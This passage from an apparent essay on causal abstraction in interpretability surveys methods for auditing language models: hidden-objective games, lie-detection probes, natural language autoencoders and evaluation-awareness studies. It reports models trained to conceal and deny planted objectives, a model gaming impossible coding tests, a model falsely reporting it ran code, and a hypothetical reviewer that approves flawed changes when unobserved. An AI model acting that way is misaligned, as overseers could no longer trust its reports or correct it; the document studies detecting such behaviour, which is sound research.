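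The test measures only effects on the output, but the result is evidence about a step in the computation. Unlike an ablation or a probe, the swap can show what the neurons contribute to the sum, because the answer after the swap depends on what the neurons represent.

Real networks can fail the test. Geiger, Lu and colleagues trained two networks to judge how pairs of sentences with words like "every" and "no" are logically related. The BERT-based network got 88% right and partly matched an algorithm that compares corresponding phrases and combines the results. The recurrent network got 46% right and showed no match to the algorithm.

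### Partial matches in a trained network

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ran the addition test on GPT-2 Small after training it to add three numbers from 1 to 10. Trained networks often spread a quantity over many neurons that also do other things, so they used a method called distributed alignment search, which swaps only part of an activation vector h:

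new h = base h + Rᵀ(R × source h − R × base h)

The rows of R are perpendicular directions of length 1. The formula replaces the base's components along these directions with the source's and leaves the rest unchanged. Gradient descent adjusts R until the network's answers after a swap match the algorithm's as often as possible.

Up to layer 4, the researchers could find each of the three numbers separately, so the model had not started adding. By layer 11 they could find only the total. In between, each partial sum matched the results of some swaps but not others. The best match was x + y, probably because the model has access to x but not z when it processes y.

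Pîslar and colleagues ask whether a hypothesis that succeeds on 70% of swaps is mostly right or completely misleading. They suggest that a network may be at different stages of the computation for different inputs, so they assign inputs to different algorithms. On a second task, with logical formulas, no single algorithm perfectly fitted more than about half of the inputs, while some pairs fitted 75% or 88%. But the method assigns each input to whichever algorithm fits it, so researchers still have to explain why the network would treat those inputs differently.

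The hypothesis that the chosen directions hold the total got a perfect score in every layer, including early layers where the model had not yet added anything. Swapping everything that determines the answer always swaps the answer, whether or not the network has computed it yet. A perfect score is therefore strong evidence only if the hypothesis could easily have failed the test.

### What the algorithm leaves out

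Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that every alignment simplifies a network by dropping variables, merging several variables into one, merging several values of a variable into one, or some combination of these. The hierarchical equality task illustrates all three operations. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results.

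In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) build a small network by hand that follows this algorithm. The network has 13 variables and the algorithm has seven. Two neurons in the first hidden layer correspond to a single variable in the algorithm, "the first pair matches". Their activations can take many values, but the variable is only true or false. The four neurons in the second hidden layer have no counterpart in the algorithm.

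The algorithm therefore omits the weights and doesn't specify whether an attention head or an MLP layer makes the comparison. Leaving out detail can improve an explanation. If a bird has learned through training to peck at anything red, it would be misleading to say that it pecked a target because the target was crimson, since it would have pecked a scarlet one too. But some of the omitted detail may help predict errors, as it does in the modular addition networks.

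The alignment records where each variable is only if every variable has its own group. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions alone does not show where a network represents anything. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that alignments are not unique, so finding one doesn't rule out other locations.

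### Can any network match any algorithm?

Distributed alignment search uses only rotations of the activations, but the general theory allows any reversible map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without limits on the map, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
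- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to fit the algorithm's variables.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The result relies heavily on the second assumption. If the activations identify the input, a complicated enough map can calculate any of the algorithm's variables from them, even if the network never does. After a swap, the map has to turn the altered values back into activations. The new combination may not correspond to any real input, so the map can send it to activations that produce the answer the algorithm predicts. The match then reflects information about the task and the network contained in the map. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

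They also tested whether researchers could find such maps in practice, using reversible neural networks as the maps. In a small network trained on hierarchical equality, linear maps matched the obvious algorithm less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which suggests that the two comparisons are easiest to find in the earlier layers. This difference disappeared with the more flexible maps. The most flexible maps also matched over 80% of swaps in a network with random weights.

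A second experiment tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences like the earlier one about John and Mary, where the model has to name the recipient. The algorithm had one internal variable, recording whether the giver was the person named first or second. Flexible maps produced a perfect match between the algorithm and untrained models of every size. They could also match it, less accurately, to the fully trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which never learned the task.

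This result goes further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. A model with random weights hasn't learned to identify who receives something, so the map must have supplied most of the solution. Linear maps were less likely to produce a false match. In the largest model, they came close to a perfect match only after full training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own.

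The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested a learned map on names that were not in its training data, it did badly. Researchers can therefore detect some false matches by testing maps on new inputs.

### Which maps to allow

The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues recommend this when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and they have no agreed way to do so.

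Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues don't want to build linearity into the theory, because doing so could hide real structure. For example, some small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's length. A rotation can't separate two occurrences of the same symbol, because both lie along the same line.

Linear maps can also produce false matches. Suppose that three neurons hold x, y and z, and an output neuron adds all three in one step. This network never computes x + y on the way to the total. But consider the direction halfway between the first two neurons. If we swap only the component along this direction, with base (1, 2, 3) and source (2, 4, 8), x + y has to rise from 3 to 6, so the swap adds 1.5 to each of the two neurons:

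(1, 2, 3) + (1.5, 1.5, 0) = (2.5, 3.5, 3)

The network then outputs 9, as the hypothesis about S predicts. The same happens for every pair of inputs, and equivalent directions work for y + z and x + z. All three algorithms therefore pass, although the network follows none of them in the intended sense. The value 2.5 is one warning sign, because no digit would produce it.

*Parasite Features* (2026) reports experiments in which linear maps produced false matches. One map connected unrelated features so that the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations alone were too limited for some tasks, but adding a more general linear map made such spurious pathways more likely. The paper still recommends trying more flexible maps when simple ones fail, as long as researchers check for these pathways.

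Geiger, Harding and Icard relate the problem to an older one in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if we can freely pair physical states with a program's states, even very simple objects carry out almost any program. Philosophers hoped to avoid this conclusion by requiring the object's parts to have the same causal relations as the program's parts. Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that this requirement is not enough if any mapping between the two sets of parts is allowed.

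Geiger and colleagues nevertheless think that a system carries out an algorithm only if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the system, perhaps after a translation such as a rotation. They are inclined to treat this condition as sufficient when the aim is to explain one precisely defined behaviour. We can use even an odd-looking map to identify which interventions on the network would have the same effects as changing a variable in the algorithm, and that kind of control is a large part of causal explanation.

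Their argument for restricting maps is about prediction. Suppose a child can do the hierarchical equality task with shapes and faces. If she compares each pair and then compares the results, we would expect her to manage with arrows too, as long as she can tell up from down. To make the same prediction about a network, we need new inputs to produce the right values in the same internal variables. A map that has little to do with how the network normally works gives us no reason to expect this.

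As evidence that linear maps can help, they cite work in which variables found with such maps helped to predict a model's behaviour on changed versions of a task, such as one with prices in an unfamiliar currency. They don't claim that linear maps are right for every system. The appropriate restriction may depend on how a system learns, and may differ between brains and artificial networks.

This seems a better answer than choosing linearity in advance, because researchers can find a map using some names or currencies and test it on others. Sutter and colleagues' map failed this kind of test, but my invented adding network would pass it, so good predictions don't guarantee that the steps are right.

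### Checking every step

Interchange intervention accuracy compares only final outputs. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, think an interpretation should also match the network's intermediate states. They divide the network and the interpretation into corresponding steps, with one function to translate activations into the interpretation's symbols and another to translate them back. They then propose four axioms, each of which may fail on only a small proportion of inputs:

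- **Prefix equivalence:** after each step, the network's translated state matches the state that the interpretation has reached from the original input.
- **Component equivalence:** if a step of the interpretation starts from the network's own translated state, it gives the right next state.
- **Prefix replaceability:** if the interpretation performs all the steps up to some point and the network does the rest, the output stays the same.
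- **Component replaceability:** if the interpretation performs just one step, the output stays the same.

Checking steps one at a time isn't enough, because small errors can add up over several steps.

They applied the axioms to a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula has ten clauses, such as "a or not b", and up to five variables, so there are at most 32 possible assignments of true or false to the variables. The transformer was right 99.76% of the time. They concluded that its first layer reads the clauses and its second layer tests the assignments, using 34 neurons that respond when certain assignments make the formula true. If any of these neurons is strongly active, the model answers "yes".

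Palumbo and colleagues compared two descriptions of these neurons. In the simpler one, a neuron is active if any assignment on its list makes the formula true. The other uses decision trees, in which an assignment can also make a neuron less active.

| | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong about the neurons' states | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Wrong about the final answer | 0.3% | 1.3% |

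The simple description predicted the answers better but predicted what happened inside the model much worse, so a comparison of outputs alone would have favored it. Even the decision trees left something out, because they describe each neuron as only on or off. When the researchers put these states back into the network, about a quarter of the answers changed unless the active neurons were set well above the threshold for "on".

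The axioms don't solve the problem of unrestricted maps. If activations identify the input, a flexible translation function could calculate every intermediate state itself, so researchers have to restrict these functions too.

Researchers also have to decide when two states count as the same. Palumbo and colleagues tested the clock algorithm, Neel Nanda and colleagues' explanation of how a network does modular addition. The explanation matched perfectly when they treated intermediate states with the same effects on later steps as equal. When they rounded the values at the angle-combining step to one decimal place, it failed on essentially every input. The differences could be harmless noise, or the network could be computing something slightly different at that step, as Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' results on similar networks suggest. We can't distinguish these possibilities with a test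 that ignores every difference without later effects.

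## Which descriptions alignment studies have used

A researcher needs a precise hypothesis about an algorithm's steps to test whether a network follows it. Alignment researchers usually start with much less, such as a suspicion that a model is hiding something. Recent studies have worked on four such tasks: finding a hidden objective, detecting deception, checking whether a model's stated reasoning is the reasoning it used, and changing a trait. Most of these studies describe components by what activates them or what information they carry, and some then test what happens when a component is changed. Far fewer trace the steps that led to an answer.

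### Finding a hidden objective

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a secret objective and others try to discover it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams succeeded in a game that Anthropic researchers ran in 2025. People who have learned the answer can't play again, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the teams with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate.

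Each model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. Further training taught them not to admit to it. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one other tool. It then made ten guesses about the behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

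Five of the tools used the model's activations:

| Tool | What it shows the agent | Kind of description | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Features active on 50 general prompts | What activates a component | Little benefit |
| Logit lens | Tokens the residual stream at layer 50 would favour if it went straight to the unembedding | Close to a direct effect | Little benefit |
| Honesty steering | Answers with and without an added "honesty" direction | Total effect | Harmful |
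| Confession steering | The same, with a direction taken from the openings of confessions | Total effect | Beat chat alone on 8 of 14 behaviours |
| Activation oracle | Another model's description of an activation in words | What information an activation carries | Beat chat alone on 8 of 14 behaviours |

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which didn't use activations, raised this to 58.0%. It had a second model write varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text, outside the chat format. The activation-based tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. On models with the stronger kind, the agent did slightly worse with these tools.

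None of the five tools describes how a component computes, so the experiment shows what other kinds of description can miss but not whether a structural one would have helped. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance. Knowing the topic was enough, because the agent could then ask the model about it.

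Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The autoencoder found closely related features, for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The features identified the topic but not what the model did with it. Amplifying them and reading the resulting code might have shown this, though Sheshadri and colleagues' results with honesty steering suggest caution. Steering models towards honesty changed what they confessed to, but they often admitted to misbehaviour they had not been trained to show. The agent wasted time on these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

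Success in these games also depends on how openly a model talks about its objective. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models for clinical use and found that agents without interpretability tools did better on models that mentioned the bias more often, with a rank correlation of 0.79. A model that never mentions its objective is harder to audit, and researchers most want to look inside such models.

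### Reading an objective from activations

The model in the 2025 game had learned from invented documents that a study by Oxford researchers listed 52 biases of reward models, the models that score answers during training. It was then trained to act on 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why. An auditor wins by discovering that the model has learned that its odd habits exploit errors in reward models.

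Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, returned to this model with a new tool. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into a few short passages of text, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that text alone. Researchers train both copies to raise this score:

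share recovered = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction ÷ mean squared distance of activations from their average)

The finished NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8. A text can score well without being true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues kept the texts readable mainly by first training both copies on short guesses, written by a Claude model, about what a language model would be thinking about while reading a passage.

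In a typical successful audit, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then ran the NLA on the response. Some of the resulting text described the behaviour as an example of "known reward model biases". These references were most common at the token that opens the assistant's turn. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA succeeded in 12–15% of audits without access to the training data, while agents with other interpretability tools succeeded in less than 3%. A sparse autoencoder found a feature for the symptom, chocolate in recipes, but not for its cause, reward-model bias.

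An NLA describes the information an activation carries, which is closer to a description of what activates a component than to either of the other two kinds. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that NLAs can't currently reveal the algorithms a model uses, and warn that the verbalizer might infer things the activation doesn't contain. Here, the verbalizer began as a copy of the audited model, so it had also learned from the documents about the Oxford study and may have supplied some of the answer from its own weights.

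This matters little for winning the game, since those weights came from the model under investigation, but it matters a lot for explaining the chocolate. The model could encode information about the biases and still add chocolate out of a habit that doesn't depend on that information. A researcher could test this by removing the information about reward models from the activation and checking whether the model still adds chocolate. If it did, the auditor would have found information the model encodes, but the cause of the behaviour would still be unknown.

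The choice of layer also mattered. The references to reward models came from an NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint. An NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned particular biases, but not reward models. An auditor who looked only at the later layer would therefore have found the biases but not what connects them. The model might use the general idea of reward models early on to select a particular bias, but a list of what each layer contains can't establish that order of steps.

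### What a deception detector has to detect

Building a deception detector requires a definition of deception. Williams and colleagues start from two standard definitions in philosophy: deceiving is intentionally causing someone to have a false belief, and lying is asserting something one does not believe. A footballer who feints deceives an opponent without lying, because a feint is not an assertion.

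These definitions exclude many false statements. A novelist, an actor and someone who has made an honest mistake can all say false things without lying. A speaker can also mislead a listener by accident, without deceiving them. These cases differ from lying and deception in what the speaker believes and intends, or in whether the speaker is asserting anything at all. It is controversial whether language models can believe, intend or assert anything.

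We could define deception by its results and call a model deceptive if it keeps giving answers that users predictably misunderstand, whatever is happening inside it. Williams and colleagues point out that a detector based on internal states can't rely on this definition. Researchers look inside a model because its internal states are supposed to make a difference, so they have to say which states those are.

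Researchers studying lying have mostly looked for beliefs. They probe a model's activations for whether a statement is true, then look for cases where the model's output contradicts this. Williams and colleagues cite an objection by the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that information about truth counts as a belief only if the system uses it, meaning that the information causes behaviour that fits its content. On this view, describing a belief includes describing its effects. Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four criteria for belief and suggested that a model's internal representations can satisfy them to different degrees.

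Even a perfect detector of suppressed knowledge wouldn't be enough for developers to decide which circuits to remove. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that withhold information. One hides an ability to write malware when it detects regulators, another withholds the home addresses of public figures, and the third responds to reports of chest pain with advice to seek emergency care instead of a diagnosis. The detector would flag all three, but developers should remove the first and probably keep the other two. The mechanism of suppression could be the same in all three, so a structural description of that mechanism alone wouldn't show which to remove either.

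### Probes for lying

Probes can be very accurate on the kind of deception used to train them. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish deceptive arguments from honest ones written by Llama and Qwen models. Accuracy was at chance for models with 1.5 billion parameters and exceeded 90% for the best reasoning models. They also searched for directions that predicted deception, removing each one before looking for the next, and found about 20 in one small model and nearly 100 in some larger ones.

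These directions may not all represent deception. Williams and colleagues cite Jacqueline Harding's argument that this method can't distinguish the property a researcher has in mind from others correlated with it. For instance, deceptive arguments might differ in tone, and a direction for tone would then help the probe too.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* describes a similar confusion in earlier work, where probes mixed up negation and lying, treating "The sky is not blue" like "The sky is green".

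*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) adds that detectors often fail on kinds of lies they weren't trained on, especially when nothing in the transcript reveals the lie. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that probes trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions often flag fiction and role-play. The philosophical definitions exclude both, so these probes may be responding to invention in general.

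Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested detectors on models that had learned to lie through training, which is closer to the situation that worries alignment researchers. They first had to check that the models were lying at all, because a model trained to say that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might say it as a reflex. They surveyed seven families of existing models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

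They therefore trained 13 models of their own. One kind acts as if the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. The belief appears in its written reasoning and also affects tasks that don't mention gender. When a user asks for a French translation of a sentence about going to a bakery, the model writes "je suis allée", with the feminine ending. On new tasks of this sort, the two versions of the gender models showed the planted belief in 60% and 78% of cases. This meets a behavioural version of Levinstein and Herrmann's requirement, because the information changes the model's behaviour in ways that fit the information's content.

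Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors:

- **Apollo probe:** a probe trained on true statements that a model completes under instructions to be honest or deceptive.
- **Did-You-Lie probe:** a probe that reads the activation where the model answers the question "did you lie?".
- **Unrelated questions:** a classifier that uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 follow-up questions that have nothing to do with the lie.
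- **Reasoning judge:** another language model that reads the conversation, including the written reasoning.

The table gives their median balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers labeled honest. Random guessing would score 0.50.

| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
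| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Reasoning judge | – | 0.82 |

The judge had an unfair advantage, because Cooney and colleagues had discarded the trained models' responses whose written reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. The Apollo probe failed partly because its threshold, which was set on ordinary text, puts nearly all the answers on the same side. Its scores still contain some information, since it scores a random lie higher than a random honest answer about 75% of the time. Cooney and colleagues also found an error in the threshold code from the 2025 study that introduced this probe. Correcting it lowered the share of lies caught from at least 96% to 73.2%, at a false alarm rate of 1%.

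Cooney and colleagues also tested the detectors on the original models, giving the gender instructions in a prompt instead of through training. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still did badly, so these detectors don't seem to generalise to this type of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, so training probably caused its drop.

Neither result shows what changed inside the trained models. The belief and the denial might still both be present, in directions the probe doesn't measure, or the model might deny knowing the user's gender without using the belief. An interchange intervention could help by swapping the activations that hold "female" for ones that hold "male", to see whether the French endings and the denial both change. A structural account would go further by showing whether the denial depends on the belief, which determines whether "lie" is the right word. Cooney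 and colleagues conclude that current detectors may be useful alongside other evidence but can't support a confident claim that a model lacks a particular belief.

### Whether stated reasoning is the reasoning used

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the simplest way to test whether this text matters is to change it. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often when a task looked like a test. They then resampled the written reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of being tested. The first model still used more type hints in tests, by 7.0%, and the gap was 65.3% in a smaller replication with a second model. The mentions therefore weren't necessary for the behaviour. This experiment tests the effect of the text, but doesn't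 show what inside the model produces the difference.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the model as showing test awareness if the NLA's text for any of them indicated it. By this measure, the model showed test awareness in 16% of runs of a test of destructive coding, although its output never mentioned this, and on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark. The figure for ordinary conversations was below 1%.

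The researchers could not directly check what the model believed, so they checked whether the measure changed as expected. Making the test prompts more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged on all 11 tests, though some differences were small enough to be noise. Adding a direction for evaluation awareness to the residual stream raised the measure, and subtracting the direction lowered it. However, the NLA reads the same stream that the researchers altered, so this second result may show only that the NLA can detect the direction they added.

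Anthropic now uses NLAs in its safety reviews. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos 5.1, an AI investigator took transcripts that monitoring had flagged as concerning and searched them for places where the NLA's text differed from what the model wrote. In one case, an early version of the model rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game and reported that the new version "wins decisively" in its runs, although the model had no way to run code. The NLA's text at those tokens described a made-up account of an experiment. In another group of cases, the model debated at length whether to take a harmful action, but the NLA's text suggested that it had already decided.

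The transcript confirms that the model ran nothing, but not that it internally represented its report as false while writing it. The claim about early decisions is even harder to check, because NLAs often get details wrong and a model can lean towards an action without having settled on it. A more convincing test would be to replace the written debate with one that reached the opposite conclusion. If the model still took the action, it is very unlikely that the debate decided it.

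### A wrong answer from a calculator

In one case from the review of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues went further and traced some of the steps. They gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a code-running tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although the system prompt had told it to report results accurately.

The NLA's text suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and then looked back at its answer. The text also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive anyone.

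The researchers checked the first part with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature influences later features and the final output. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the original problem. When the model wrote its answer, it attended to both this earlier result and the tool's output, where a feature for "ends in 92" was active. The earlier result received more attention, and the model gave it as the answer.

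The graph outlines the computation as a competition between two candidate answers. A list of what the activations contain includes both arithmetic and deception, but doesn't show which of them produced the answer. The graph is evidence that the arithmetic did, which changes what the failure looks like. It doesn't explain why the model attended more to its own result than to the tool's, which would require studying the QK circuits. An explanation would matter to a developer, because a model that trusts its own arithmetic needs a different remedy from one that ignores tools in general. The graph's estimates also need a direct test. If they are right, suppressing the "ends with 91" features should make the model report 492.

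### Changing a trait

Sometimes researchers can find the source of a trait without knowing its mechanism. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The NLA's text referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. The model seemed to be guessing the user's first language from slight cues. The researchers therefore suspected a fault in the training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. Correcting the data did not require knowing which heads or layers carried the guess.

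Evaluation awareness is harder to deal with, because nobody knows how it affects behaviour. For Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, researchers took prompts designed to tempt the model into misbehaving and looked for features that these prompts activated more strongly as training progressed. One was a feature for "fake or suspicious content". The researchers then inhibited such features during simulated scenarios. In one, the model had an incentive to train a classifier on user data marked "do not use". It normally refused, but with the "fake or suspicious content" feature inhibited, it used the data while stating that this violated the policy.

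Overall, inhibiting these features made unethical behaviour more common, though never more common than in two earlier Claude models. To test whether the features also mattered when nobody altered them, the researchers sampled 1,000 responses to 100 tempting prompts and tried to predict misbehaviour from how active the features were. Among responses that didn't mention being tested, the features' activity predicted misbehaviour weakly, but better than chance. The intervention alone would not have shown that the features explain a small part of the variation in the model's ordinary behaviour.

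The card says that researchers "do not yet understand" the mechanism, and at least three are possible:

- The model might behave well in order to pass the test.
- Noticing a test might remind the model of its ethical principles, as the card suggests.
- The feature might make the model wary of anything suspicious, including a suspicious instruction, in which case inhibiting it removes caution as well as awareness of the test.

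All three explanations predict more misbehaviour when researchers inhibit the feature, but they have different implications for ordinary use. If the first is true, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how the model acts when it thinks nobody is checking. If the second is true, a reminder in the system prompt might have the same effect as the test. If the third is true, the experiment underestimates how well the model behaves in real use, where its caution would be intact. Tracing what later components read from the feature could help distinguish these explanations, as could more specific effect tests, such as inhibiting the feature while reminding the model of its principles.

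The same issue has come up with later models. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, as quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*, says that inhibiting the model's evaluation awareness led to "modest increases" in some misbehaviour. Anthropic reports that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5 seem to largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

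### Editing a description to change behaviour

NLAs also make it possible to change a model by editing a description of its activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt indicating that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They took the NLA's text for one token in the system prompt, replaced "reward" with "penalty", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two reconstructions, Δ, gave them a direction to add to the original activation h:

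new h = h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

α sets the strength of the edit. After the edit, the model gave odd numbers much more often, and a random direction of the same size had less effect. Since the edit changed only whether the text referred to a reward or a penalty, it is unlikely to have worked just by promoting odd numbers directly. This is good evidence that the model uses the information about rewards to choose its answer. But the original behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

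They used the same method on a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The model normally rhymes this with "rabbit", and the NLA's text at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. After they changed the rabbit to a mouse in that text, the new direction worked in about half the attempts. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6.

Replacing the activation did work consistently on the older Claude Haiku 3.5. For that model, the researchers had trained the NLA at the layer where earlier work had located rhyme planning. The layer may not be the only reason for the different results, because the models are also different. But the results fit the researchers' suggestion that on Opus 4.6 they may have been editing the wrong layer, or only one of several places where the model stores its plan. In both models, the NLA's text described the plan correctly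 but didn't show where an edit would work.

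## Does alignment need structure, effects or both?

Alignment researchers can't describe every component of a large model in every way, so they have to decide what to look for. There are arguments for focusing on effects, for focusing on structure, and for thinking that both are less useful for safety than they seem.

### The argument for effects

The case for describing effects has three steps:

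1. The harm an AI system can do lies in its behaviour.
2. A component matters to that behaviour only through what it contributes.
3. So alignment researchers need to describe what components contribute, not how they compute it.

An AI that seizes power from people is equally dangerous whichever circuits it uses. If researchers defined power-seeking by one particular circuit, they would miss models that seek power through other circuits. Behaviour is also easier to check, because researchers can often run a model in a given situation and see whether it behaves badly. They would need better interpretability methods than they have to check whether it has an internal goal that conflicts with its developers' aims. A behavioural definition can also be useful when people misunderstand the underlying mechanism. Many eighteenth-century chemists wrongly thought that burning released a substance called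 phlogiston, but they could still recognise a fire.

These are good reasons to accept step 1, as long as "behaviour" includes what a system would do in situations that haven't come up yet. A model that would sabotage its developers if it got the chance is already dangerous, even if it has never done anything wrong.

Step 2 is true in the sense that a component that could never change the output could do no harm. But a component's contribution depends on what the researcher compares it with. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, chose 12 neurons that seemed to help a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, answer A-or-B questions about capitals. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right letter by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Neurons chosen on one set of questions had nearly as large an effect on another.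 But giving the neurons the values they had on other questions about capitals changed nothing, because those values were almost the same for every question.

Both measurements are correct. The neurons supply a roughly constant signal that the model depends on, but they don't seem to carry any information about Paris. A researcher who made only one of the measurements would have called the neurons either important or irrelevant, depending on which one.

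### Two models that pass the same tests

Step 3 doesn't follow, because researchers can measure effects only on the inputs they try. Suppose two models review changes to a company's software. Model A rejects any change with a security flaw. Model B does the same if its input includes a notice that a person will check its decision, and otherwise approves every change. Every test happens to include this notice, so the models agree on every test.

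A head in model B encodes that a person will check. The head writes the same thing in every test, so replacing its output with the average over the tests, or with its output from another test, would change nothing. Replacing the output with zero might make the model approve a flawed change, if the model treats zero as the absence of a person. But the researcher wouldn't know whether the ablation had exposed a hidden rule or just broken the model.

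A researcher who traced what the head reads could do better. The head's QK circuit would show that it attends to mentions of a person, which suggests running the model on a prompt without one. That test is quick and settles the question. The structural description would show which behavioural test to run, but the test would still be needed.

Defenders of effect-based explanations can reply that a careful tester would have tried this anyway. A tester would plausibly try a condition as obvious as human oversight, but is less likely to try every condition a model might have learned. Testing can also correct a structural description, as it did for the head that attends to years only up to 1986.

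### The argument for structure

The opposing argument starts from the limits of testing:

1. Developers can't test a model in every situation where it might be dangerous.
2. To predict what it would do in the untested ones, they need to know how it computes its behaviour.
3. Researchers can recover that computation.
4. So alignment researchers need structural descriptions.

Step 1 is hard to dispute because there are too many situations to test, some would be too dangerous to set up, and a model that recognises a test may act differently outside it.

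Step 2 is too strong, since people often predict what animals and other people will do without knowing how their brains work. According to *The limited upside of interpretability*, the most efficient way to predict what a complex agent will do in an environment is usually to run it there. That doesn't help with situations that developers can't safely set up or haven't thought of. A more promising alternative to tracing the system's computation, also suggested in the essay, is to build simplified models of the whole system, which could make robust predictions about new situations.

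A weaker version of step 2 is more plausible, namely that an accurate structural description generalises better than a record of behaviour. Someone who knows the steps of a computation can work out what it would produce from an untried input, or what would happen without one of the components. Knowing only that a component passed a behavioural test isn't enough to make these predictions, because the component may do other things on other inputs.

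This advantage depends on the description being right. Believers in phlogiston could explain why a fire goes out in a closed space by supposing that the air had absorbed all the phlogiston it could hold. A mistaken mechanism like that can stop people from noticing how little they understand.

*Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved* reports a small pilot that seems to favour behavioural evidence even in new situations. The accuracy of a probe on a model's activations fell to chance on unfamiliar data, while predictions based on behavioural features held up. But a probe detects information without describing any steps, so this result counts against probes more than against structural descriptions.

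### Can researchers recover the computation?

Most of the relevant experiments concern step 3. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would support this step, since they think networks contain explanations that researchers can extract. But more than one circuit can pass the usual tests for the same behaviour, as Méloux and colleagues found in tiny networks and Makou and colleagues found in language models.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for circuits with as little in common as possible. They searched GPT-2 for a circuit that could do the task with John and Mary while every other connection was set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections but shared only 96, and both chose the right name every time. As the researchers collected 20 such circuits, the set of connections common to all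 of them kept shrinking. They also found a circuit with just three connections. When they excluded any one of the three, the search still found other good circuits.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model normally has several mechanisms for the task. This differs from self-repair, where a backup takes over after damage. They still regard each circuit as "meaningful and causally relevant", but as only one of many realisations.

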